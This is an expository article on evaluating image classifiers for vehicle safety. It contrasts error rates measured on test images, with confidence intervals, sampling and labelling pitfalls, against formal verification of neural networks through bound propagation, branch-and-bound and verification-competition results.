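# Measured error rates and formal proofs in the evaluation of image classifiers

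## Image classifiers, their two kinds of error, and two kinds of claim about them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier in a car might sort camera frames into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and one in an aircraft might flag the frames that show a runway. In both cases a machine acts on the answer, so the people who build and approve these machines need to know how far they can rely on the classifier. They can run it on a sample of images that people have already labelled and count how often it errs, which gives an error rate for that mix of images. Or they can prove mathematically that its output meets some condition for every image in a stated set. The proof covers only the images in that set, and the condition must be one that someone has managed to write down exactly.

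### From pixels to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour frame 200 pixels wide and 100 high has 20,000 pixels, and each pixel holds three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. The classifier receives all 60,000 numbers. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step after each (a common one replaces every negative result with zero). A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network gives mostly right answers on a large collection of labelled images. Engineers do not choose the weights by hand or write a rule for what a person looks like.

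The network outputs one raw score per class. Most designs then raise the constant e to the power of each score and divide each result by the total, so that the new scores are positive and add up to one. Raw scores of 2.0 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "no pedestrian" become 0.82 and 0.18. The 0.82 looks like a probability, but the arithmetic alone does not guarantee that 82 in every 100 frames with that score contain a pedestrian.

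Engineers turn a score into a decision by setting a threshold. The classifier reports a pedestrian when the pedestrian score reaches the threshold, and reports none otherwise. If they lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the classifier also reports a pedestrian in every frame that scored between the two values. Some of those frames show people at dusk or half behind a parked van, and others show only shadows and signposts. Lowering the threshold can therefore only remove misses and add false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. At a threshold of zero, the classifier reports a pedestrian in every frame and so misses nobody, while at a threshold above one it never reports a pedestrian.

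Engineers often plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, a name that dates from radar engineering in the Second World War. For each threshold, the curve shows the share of real objects found against the share of empty images that raise an alarm. Its shape depends on how much the scores of the two kinds of image overlap. If every frame with a pedestrian scored higher than every frame without one, some threshold would give no errors. When the scores overlap, changing the threshold only selects a different point on the curve, and improving the curve requires a better classifier or camera.

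### A pedestrian classifier with 10,000 test images

An invented example will serve from here on. Engineers fix the threshold of a pedestrian classifier and run it on 10,000 labelled images. Of these, 1,000 contain a pedestrian and 9,000 do not. The classifier misses the pedestrian in 12 of the 1,000 and raises a false alarm on 90 of the 9,000. A confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each prediction occurred for each true class, sets out the result:

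| | Classifier reports a pedestrian | Classifier reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image contains a pedestrian | 988 | 12 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Image contains no pedestrian | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 | 9,000 |

A false positive, or false alarm, is a case in which the classifier reports something that is not there. A false negative, or miss, is a case in which it fails to report something that is there. Each error has its own rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

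- false-negative rate = misses ÷ images that contain a pedestrian = 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2%
- false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ images that do not = 90 ÷ 9,000 = 1.0%

The 102 errors give an overall error rate of 1.02%, but that figure combines missed pedestrians with false alarms. A program that always answered "no pedestrian" would be right on 90% of these images and miss every person. Separate rates for the two kinds of error also don't depend heavily on how common pedestrians are, provided that the pedestrians and the empty scenes are of the same kind as in the test. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common pedestrians are. In the test, 90 of the 1,078 alarms were false, about one in twelve. On a road where only one frame in a hundred shows a pedestrian, a classifier with the same two error rates would produce about as many false alarms as true ones.

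### A claim about frequency and a claim about every image

An engineer would like to use figures like these to draw a conclusion about images that nobody has tested. One kind of conclusion refers to the operating distribution, which is the set of images the classifier receives in use, with their frequencies. The other kind refers to a chosen set of images and a specification, which states exactly which outputs are allowed for which inputs. In the table below, *f* is the classifier, *x* an image, *D* the operating distribution and *S* a set of images.

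| | Frequency claim | For-all claim |
|---|---|---|
| In words | On images drawn from this distribution, the probability of a miss is at most *p* | For every image in this set, the output satisfies this condition |
| In symbols | for *x* drawn from *D*: Pr[ *f*(*x*) = "no pedestrian", given that *x* contains a pedestrian ] ≤ *p* | for all *x* in *S*: *f*(*x*) satisfies the condition |
| What makes it false | misses that make up more than the share *p* | a single counterexample in *S* |

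A frequency claim allows exceptions without specifying which images they are. It also weights images by how often they occur, so a scene that a car encounters every morning counts far more than one it encounters once in ten years. A for-all claim does not weight images, so a single failure on any image in its set refutes it, however improbable that image is.

An example of a for-all claim starts with one of the 988 images in which the classifier found the pedestrian. Let *S* be the set of all images that differ from it by at most 2 brightness levels in each of the 60,000 values, a change that a human viewer would hardly notice. The specification requires the output "pedestrian" for every image in *S*. Each value can take up to five settings, so *S* may hold as many as 5 to the power of 60,000 images, a number with about 42,000 digits. That is too many to test one by one, so formal verification,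 which means proving that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set, has to analyze the function *f* itself. The frequency claim needs different evidence. The measured 1.2% describes only the 1,000 images tested, and extending it to the distribution they came from requires a confidence bound, a limit that allows for chance variation in the sample.

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, by Goodfellow and Papernot, describes the limit of testing in terms of bounds on the number of failures. Finding *n* inputs on which a system fails shows that at least *n* such inputs exist. A security engineer wants an upper bound, because an attacker can pick inputs that the testers never tried. Goodfellow and Papernot thought that testing on naturally occurring images was enough for traditional applications. That is harder to accept for a car that has to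 brake for people, even without an attacker, because the images it fails on may have something in common, such as darkness.

### Why neither claim implies the other

A low miss rate does not prove that a classifier reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one. In the example, the classifier missed a pedestrian in 12 images, and each of them refutes that claim. A classifier with one miss in a million would also fail it. The 988 successes do not show that the classifier is correct on similar images. One of them may have a near neighbour, different by a single brightness level at some of its pixels, on which the output changes to "no pedestrian". A camera may never produce exactly that neighbour, in which case the flaw does not affect the miss rate in use. Even a true miss rate of zero is compatible with failing images, provided they have probability zero under the operating distribution.

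Conversely, satisfying the specification does not by itself imply a low miss rate. Suppose a crude program stores the 988 images and answers "pedestrian" for any image within 2 brightness levels of a stored one and "no pedestrian" for everything else. The for-all claim holds around all 988 images, and the proof takes one line, so the program satisfies the specification. In traffic, however, it would miss almost every pedestrian, because ordinary camera noise and a slightly different scene will make a new image differ from every stored one by more than 2 levels in at least one of its 60,000 values.

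A weaker specification might require only that the output stay the same throughout the neighbourhood of a given image, so a classifier can meet it even when its output is wrong. An engineer could prove that the output stays the same around one of the 12 missed images. The proof would be sound, but it would show that the classifier also misses that pedestrian under every small change of brightness.

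Deriving a frequency claim from a for-all claim requires an extra premise. If at least 99% of the pedestrian images met in use fell inside *S*, and the classifier provably answered "pedestrian" throughout *S*, then its miss rate could not exceed 1%. But the 99% figure describes the operating distribution, and a proof about the network cannot establish it. If *S* consists of small neighbourhoods around test images, the true share is probably close to zero. Goodfellow and Papernot made the related point that nobody can list in advance all the natural images around which a classifier's answer ought to be constant. Researchers choose small neighbourhoods because people readily agree that nothing of substance changes within them. The full region in which the right answer stays the same is presumably larger and has no simple shape.

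### Braking for people and not for shadows

Both kinds of error matter in automatic emergency braking, which uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), issued by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires a new car to stop on the test track without touching a pedestrian mannequin and to pass two tests for false activation. NHTSA uses "false positive" to mean that the vehicle brakes when no crash is imminent. A classifier's false positive on a single frame does not necessarily cause this, since the braking software may wait for confirmation from further frames or another sensor.

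A miss can lead to injury or death, even at walking pace. NHTSA estimated that a pedestrian struck at up to 5 mph has a 75% chance of a minor injury, a 4% chance of a moderate one, and a 1% chance of a serious one or worse. When carmakers asked that cars be allowed to touch the mannequin at up to 10 km/h, the agency estimated that this would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and one death a year.

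A false alarm puts other people at risk, chiefly those in the vehicle behind. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, argued that more sensitive systems would also detect obstacles where none exist. This is the same threshold trade-off. In the association's simulation of one test with a partly hidden pedestrian, a compliant car responded within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver following it could react. NHTSA called the fear speculative because the carmakers had no data showing that false alarms would increase, but the agency had no such data either. It had figures for the injuries that low-speed contact causes, but it conceded that it could not quantify how often false activations occur, and its cost estimate assumed the same rate as in existing cars. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports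 that in November 2026 the agency proposed moving the standard's main deadline from 2029 to 2031, citing tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the vehicle responds to it. According to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, truck drivers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass triggered their brakes, and a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks began with 18 complaints, some about trucks that came to a complete stop in their lane. By contrast, the regulator found little demonstrated risk in Teslas that slowed for no visible reason, and it closed its inquiry into nearly 695,000 of them in July 2026. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports 45 complaints in 2024, 19 in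 2025 and three in 2026 up to that point. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph, and none stopped. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) attributes the slowing to driver-assistance functions such as cruise control rather than to emergency braking. Complaints are also a poor measure of the false-positive rate, because they don't show how often the car rightly did nothing.

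The best threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a lower threshold in the running example cut the misses from 12 to 5 and raised the false alarms from 90 to 400. That is 310 more false alarms for 7 fewer misses, or about 44 for each miss avoided, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 44 times as harmful as a false alarm. On the road where one frame in a hundred shows a pedestrian, the same change in the two rates adds about 490 false alarms for each miss avoided. A designer who sets the threshold using only the test images doesn't know how many extra false alarms each avoided miss will add in traffic.

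Designers can also reduce false alarms after the classifier has run, but this too can delay the response to a real hazard. In 2018 a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The vehicle carried lidar (a laser range-finder) and radar as well as cameras. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB found that its system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but did not correctly predict her path or slow down for her. If any detection counted as a success, this would not have been recorded as a miss. The system did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms.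 IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it held back any planned braking for a full second while alerting the human operator. The car struck her at 39 mph, and at that speed it covered about 17 metres during that second.

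## What an error rate measured on test images establishes

The pedestrian classifier missed 12 of the 1,000 pedestrians in its test, a rate of 1.2%. Engineers use that figure to estimate *p*, the probability that the classifier misses the pedestrian in a new image from the same source. The source is the process that supplied the test images, including the cameras, towns, weather and rule for picking frames. If cars in use encounter a different mix of images, *p* no longer describes them, however many images from the original source the engineers test.

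The estimate also requires that the engineers draw each image independently, that the labels be right, and that nobody have used the test images to build or choose the classifier. Under these conditions the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The probability of exactly *k* misses in *n* pedestrian images is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where *p* is the probability of a miss on each image and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* images out of *n*.

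### An interval around 1.2%

A classifier that misses 1% of pedestrians could easily produce 12 misses in 1,000, and so could one that misses 1.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every value of *p* that is reasonably compatible with the count. At the 95% level, its two limits are the solutions of these equations:

- upper limit: the *p* at which Pr(12 or fewer misses in 1,000) = 2.5%
- lower limit: the *p* at which Pr(12 or more misses in 1,000) = 2.5%

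Each probability is a sum of binomial terms, so the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, with *i* running from 0 to 12 and *n* = 1,000. The lower and upper limits are 0.62% and 2.09%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be about half the measured one or 1.7 times as high. The 90 false alarms on 9,000 empty images give an interval from 0.80% to 1.23%, which is narrower relative to the measured rate because relative width depends mainly on the number of errors found.

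The 95% means that if the engineers repeated the whole test many times with fresh images, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain *p*. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, but the interval is often somewhat wider than necessary. A common shortcut takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.53% to 1.87%. Its upper limit is lower than the exact one, so a safety claim based on it may understate how high the error rate could be. If the test records no misses, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had shown that the classifier never errs.

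### Tests without a single miss

Suppose instead that the classifier finds the pedestrian in all *n* images. A classifier with miss rate *p* does this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, set that probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The table uses this rule to give the number of images needed to support a given miss rate. The last column shows how many frames the engineers would have to collect at random on a road where one frame in 1,000 contains a pedestrian.

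| Miss rate to support | Pedestrian images without a miss, exact | Rule of three | Random frames to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 | about 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | about 3 million |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 | about 3 billion |

A classifier that barely meets the target will almost always fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of classifying 2,995 images without a miss. To pass nine times in ten, its miss rate has to be about 0.0035%, some 28 times lower than the target. Engineers can plan a larger test that allows a few misses, but they have to fix the plan beforehand. With one miss allowed, supporting 0.1% takes about 4,740 images. If a team finds a miss in its first 2,995 images and then keeps adding images until the bound falls to 0.1%, the classifier has had several chances to pass, and the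 5% limit on wrong conclusions no longer holds.

### The same error rates on a road with few pedestrians

As long as the two error rates stay at 1.2% and 1.0%, engineers can work out how many of the alarms will be true on any road. If π is the share of images that contain a pedestrian, the share of alarms that are true is

π × (1 − miss rate) ÷ [ π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-positive rate ]

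The table applies the formula to a million images.

| Images with a pedestrian | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (as in the test) | 98,800 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,880 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 988 | 9,990 | 9% |

On the emptiest road, then, ten out of eleven alarms are false. To raise the share of true alarms there back to 92%, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%. Their present test could not confirm such a low rate, because even if the classifier had raised no false alarms on the 9,000 empty images, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.033%.

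The answer "no pedestrian" is more likely to be correct where pedestrians are rarer. In the test, one such answer in 744 was wrong, and on the emptiest road about one in 82,000 would be. The classifier would still miss 1.2% of the pedestrians who step into that road. A supplier could truthfully advertise either this miss rate or the much smaller share of "no pedestrian" answers that are wrong.

### Frames from one drive

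A person who takes four seconds to cross in front of a car appears in 120 images from a camera that records 30 frames a second. All 120 show the same coat, background and light. If the classifier misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next, so the second frame adds little information. Consecutive misses are also a problem for braking software that waits for detections in several frames.

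Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give an equally precise estimate. For *n* images in groups of *m*, it is

n ÷ [ 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ]

where ρ is the correlation between the results for two images in the same group. Suppose the 1,000 pedestrian images show only 50 different encounters, with 20 frames of each. If the frames of an encounter were unrelated (ρ = 0), the effective size would be the full 1,000. If they always succeeded or failed together (ρ = 1), it would be 50. At ρ = 0.5 it is about 95, and the interval for the miss rate widens from 0.62–2.09% to roughly 0.04–6%.

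The effect is just as strong in a test without misses. A team might report 3,000 frames without a miss and claim that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. If those frames came from 60 encounters, and the classifier would either catch or miss all the frames of an encounter, the right bound would be about 5%. Even the number of encounters may overstate the evidence, because encounters on the same drive share a camera, a town and the weather. The engineers can estimate ρ from their own results, or recompute the miss rate many times on random selections of whole drives and see how much it varies.

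When engineers randomly divide frames from recorded drives into training and test images, nearly every test frame has a very similar neighbour in the training set. The network may recognize the scene it learned from, so the measured miss rate is weak evidence of how well it will perform on new streets. Engineers can avoid this by assigning each drive entirely to either the training set or the test set.

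### Test images that helped to choose the classifier

Engineers usually build several versions of a classifier, and if they choose the one that does best on the test images, its measured error rate tends to be too low. Suppose they train 20 versions, all with a true miss rate of 1.2%, and test each on the same 1,000 pedestrian images. If the versions err independently, the best one will typically miss about 6. The team picks that version and honestly reports a miss rate of 0.6%, half the true rate. Setting the decision threshold on the test images has a similar effect, because the engineers choose the value that works best on those images.

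If the test images were used to choose among candidate classifiers, the simplest remedy is to measure the chosen classifier's error rate on a second set of images, kept unused until the classifier is final. Another is to widen the margin of error to account for the choice. One textbook bound covers *N* candidates at once. With 95% confidence, no candidate's true error rate exceeds its measured rate on *n* images by more than √( ln(N/0.05) ÷ 2n ). This bound is cruder than Clopper–Pearson, but it shows how the margin grows with the number of candidates. For 1,000 images, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with one candidate and 5.5 with 20.

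The same formula explains why engineers do not use the error rate on the training images instead. Training chooses among all possible settings of the weights, so for a network of one million 32-bit weights, *N* is 2 to the power of 32 million. Even with a million training images, the margin is more than 300 percentage points, and the bound is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, which Goodfellow and Papernot called the verification counterpart of measuring error on a test set, though they added that its guarantees are often too conservative for engineers to use in practice. Their criticism is fair for bounds that have to cover every classifier that training might have produced. A classifier that was final before anyone opened the test set needs a bound for only one candidate, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is usable for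 that purpose.

### Wrong labels

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 images labelled "pedestrian" show a statue or a shadow. A perfect classifier would report no pedestrian in those five, and the test would count them as misses. The classifier's measured miss rate would be 0.5%, and adding images with the same rate of labelling errors would not lower it. Even careful labelling is not accurate enough to test for very low miss rates. If one label in 100,000 were wrong, a test on three million pedestrian images would record about 30 misses for a perfect classifier, but the plan in the table above allows none.

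Wrong labels can also hide real misses. Suppose the labellers overlooked people at dusk in 20 of the 9,000 "empty" images, and the classifier missed them in 15 of those. Those 15 misses count as correct answers in the test. The true result is 27 misses in 1,020 pedestrian images, or 2.6%, which is outside the interval calculated from the recorded misses.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used to compare classifiers since 2012. Seven trained annotators worked through related classes in groups, with suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. For example, one image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Nearly a third of the wrong labels belong to images that contain no object from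 any of the 1,000 classes, so no answer could be right.

Correcting the labels changed some models' scores much more than others. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose text-and-image model, gained 5.1 percentage points, partly because the new scoring accepts the label of any object in a picture that contains several. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models compared, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. On the roughly 4,150 images where the correction replaced one class with another, EVA-02 was right only about a third of the time. Since its total hardly changed, it must have given the original, wrong label about as often. Presumably the labels on its training images contain similar mistakes. If so, the old test counted errors that EVA-02 shared with the labellers as correct answers.

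The 12% should not be applied to pedestrians, because telling two species of viper apart is much harder than noticing a person, and Volkov and colleagues concede that their annotators were not wildlife experts. But street images also contain doubtful cases. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed labels in four well-known collections, including two of street scenes, Cityscapes and KITTI. For one figure in Cityscapes, the review assigned a weight of 0.76 to "person", 0.05 to "rider" and 0.20 to "can't solve". If a test allows only one label per figure, some of the recorded errors will depend on which label is chosen in cases like this.

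Wrong labels are especially common among the images that a classifier appears to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, half of which come from ImageNet, and traced 5,646 of them back to their originals. In an earlier relabelling project, raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of these images, compared with 6% of all ImageNet validation images. An engineer should therefore check all 12 recorded misses, since some may be labelling mistakes. But if she corrects only those, the miss rate can only fall. Any people whom both the labeller and the classifier overlooked are in the 8,910 images counted as correctly empty, so she also has to recheck a random sample of those images to estimate how many people were overlooked.

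### Lower bounds on failures and upper bounds on their frequency

Goodfellow and Papernot's claim that testing gives only a lower bound on failures is true of the number of failing inputs, which is how they explained it. However, they worded it as a claim about the failure rate, so the upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval appears to refute it.

Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 images at random from the neighbourhood *S* of the running example, where every image lies within 2 brightness levels of a given one, and the classifier labels them all "pedestrian". By the rule of three, she can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 0.1% of the neighbourhood. But the number of images in *S* has about 42,000 digits, and dividing it by 1,000 removes only three of them. The classifier could still fail on an immense number of images, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

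Attackers use the network's own weights to find the small changes that lower the pedestrian score fastest. Engineers can test with the same tools, but a test that finds no failures is hard to interpret. As Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out, a model can withstand a quick attack such as the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel once in the most damaging direction, and still fail against a slower search by numerical optimization. The binomial formula does not apply to the images an attack program produces, because they are not a random sample of the images the next attacker will use. The failures the program finds do give a lower bound on how many exist.

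If the engineers draw test images at random from a fixed distribution, 12 misses in 1,000 support an upper limit of 2.09% on the error rate across that distribution, including images nobody has tested. The essay acknowledges this when it describes learning theory as bounding the error rate on naturally occurring inputs. Such a bound does not protect against someone who chooses the images, because an attacker who has found one failing image can present it every time.

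Even without an attacker, the bound is weaker than a proof, because a classifier that exceeds the limit can still pass the test. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of classifying 2,995 images without a miss. If regulators tested 20 classifiers with miss rates just above that limit, they could expect to approve about one. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% would raise the number of images to about 4,600.

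### Reporting the result

The international standard for such measurements is still a draft. ISO/IEC (2026) registered it as DIS 4213 on 29 May 2026, and it is due to replace a technical specification from 2022. The draft covers methods for measuring the performance of AI models in classification, regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation. Its scope includes no maximum acceptable miss rate, and a standard this general is unlikely to set one for a car's camera. Whoever approves the car has to decide on the limit and the evidence for it.

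A percentage alone is not enough for that decision. Three misses in 250 images are also 1.2%, but their 95% interval runs from 0.25% to 3.5%. With the counts for each true class, a regulator can compute the interval and work out what share of alarms would be true on a given road. To judge whether to trust the interval, she also needs to know how many separate drives the images came from, what a second check of the labels found, and how many versions the developers tried on the same test set.

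## What a proof about a neural network establishes

The neighbourhood *S* of the running example holds far too many images to test one by one, but a proof can cover them all. A trained network is a fixed formula made of sums, products and comparisons, and a program called a verifier can work out how low or high the formula's result can go without computing it for every input. The verifier's answer holds for every image in *S*, provided that the verifier works correctly and that the formula it analysed is the one that runs in the car.

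### The property in symbols

Let *y* be the right class for an image, and let score(*k*, *x*) be the raw score that the network gives class *k* on image *x*. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define verification of an image classifier as proving that the right class beats every other class throughout a set:

for all *x* in *S* and every class *k* other than *y*: score(*y*, *x*) − score(*k*, *x*) > 0

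The margin is the smallest of these differences. The classifier is right about *x* when the margin is positive, so a proof has to show that the margin stays above zero everywhere in *S*. Usually *S* contains every image in which each value is within a perturbation radius, ε, of the corresponding value in a given image. If the classifier is right about the given image, the property is then equivalent to local robustness, which means that the predicted class stays the same throughout *S*.

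Verifiers usually rescale brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, so the 2 brightness levels of the running example become ε = 2/255. They also treat each value as a real number, so *S* includes images with a brightness of 127.4, which an ordinary image file cannot store. A proof still covers every image in *S* that such a file can store, but a counterexample may be an image that it cannot.

The property uses raw scores, while the pedestrian classifier compares a converted score with a threshold *t*. With two classes, the converted pedestrian score reaches *t* exactly when the raw pedestrian score exceeds the other raw score by at least ln(*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)). This minimum difference is zero for a threshold of 0.5 and −0.85 for a threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold therefore makes it easier to prove that the classifier finds a pedestrian throughout a neighbourhood, but harder to prove that it raises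 no false alarm around an empty scene. The threshold trades off the two error rates in the same way.

Many vehicles use object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class. *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same set of images and changes only the condition on the output. A detector misses an object if no box has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Requiring only the right number of boxes is not enough, because a missed pedestrian and a false alarm would cancel out in the total.

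### Bounds for a network with two inputs

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Its neurons compute

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

Let h1 be the score for "no pedestrian" and h2 the score for "pedestrian", so that the margin is h2 − h1. At the input (1.0, 0.5), h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 1.5, so the margin is 1.0. Does the margin stay positive if each input may change by up to ε = 0.3?

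The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity forward through the network. This is the plainest form of bound propagation:

- x1 lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and x2 between 0.2 and 0.8.
- x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1.1.
- x1 + x2 lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and so does h2.
- The margin is therefore at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

The bound is correct, but it allows a negative margin, so it does not prove that the margin is always positive. It combines the lowest h2, which requires x1 = 0.7, with the highest h1, which requires x1 = 1.3, although no single input can produce both.

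The calculation improves if it treats separately the inputs for which h1 is active, meaning that x1 − x2 is zero or more, and those for which it is not:

- If h1 is active, then h1 = x1 − x2, and the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2. Since x2 is at least 0.2, the margin is at least 0.4.
- If h1 is inactive, then h1 = 0, and the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.9.

The two cases cover every input in the set, so the margin is always at least 0.4 and the property is true. In this method, called branch-and-bound, the verifier splits the problem into cases, computes a lower bound on the margin for each, drops the cases whose bound is positive, and splits the others again. It doesn't need to split on h2 here, because x1 + x2 is positive for every input in the set.

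Each neuron whose sign is undetermined can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could produce about 10^30 cases. Nobody expects to find a method that is fast for every network. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester has built small networks that encode 3-SAT logic puzzles, and verifying such a network amounts to solving its puzzle. No known method solves all large 3-SAT puzzles efficiently.

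A verifier can also split the inputs. In the example, it can cut the square of inputs at x2 = 0.5 and then the lower half at x1 = 1.0. Plain intervals now give a margin of at least 0.4 in the upper rectangle and at least 0.1 in each of the two lower ones, which is again a proof. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few of them. For a frame with 60,000 values, cutting each range once would produce 2^60,000 boxes, so verifiers of image classifiers mostly split on neurons.

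They also reduce the number of splits by computing better bounds. Linear bound propagation expresses the limits on a neuron as straight-line formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers. When x1 − x2 runs from −0.1 to 1.1, h1 never exceeds 11/12 × (x1 − x2 + 0.1), the line that joins the two ends of its graph. Subtracting this from h2 = x1 + x2 gives

margin ≥ 1/12 × x1 + 23/12 × x2 − 11/120

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. Linear bounds therefore prove the property at ε = 0.3 without any split, but they fail at a larger radius where splitting still succeeds:

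| Lower bound on the margin | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.45 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Linear bounds | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Splitting on h1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

### Proved, violated or undecided

At ε = 0.6 even splitting gives a negative bound, and this time the property is false. Near (1.0, 0.5) the margin equals 2 × x2, so an attacker lowers x2 as far as the radius allows. One step of the fast gradient sign method gives the input (1.0, −0.1), where h1 = 1.1, h2 = 0.9 and the margin is −0.2. Running the network once on this input confirms the counterexample. Verifiers commonly begin with such attacks because an attack takes much less computation than a proof.

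A verifier can also stop without deciding whether a property holds. At ε = 0.45, a tool that used only linear bounds would find neither a proof nor a counterexample and would return "undecided". The split shows that the property is true at that radius, but for a different network with the same result, it could be false. An engineer therefore can't count undecided images as safe or as unsafe.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when a counterexample exists. Plain intervals are sound because their bounds are always true, however loose. A verifier is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the PyRAT developers' claim that their verifier is complete for networks built from max(0, …) neurons. A complete verifier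 may need years for a single image, so in practice users set a time limit, and an image that exceeds it remains undecided.

### Networks and radii within reach in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, is the best public record of what verifiers can do. The organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each task. A task consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property. Seven tools completed the 2025 evaluation. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and comes from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

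It won again in July 2026, against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Many of those tasks concern aircraft advisories, power grids or text, so the table below gives its results only on the image-recognition task sets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 10, 100 and 200 classes.

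| Set of tasks | Weights per network | Tasks | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet) | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CORA (digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Distribution shift (sheared digits) | 0.3–0.9 million | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
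| MetaRoom (indoor objects, moving camera) | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT (CIFAR-10) | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO (object detection) | unclear (given as 22,000 to 37 million for a single network) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The people who proposed the tasks chose them for difficulty, so these counts don't estimate how often a classifier is robust. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that simple linear bounds could already prove robust. As a result, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses attacks and linear bounds without branching, proved nothing on CIFAR-100, though it found all 33 counterexamples. The 127 proofs there therefore depended on branching or other refinements.

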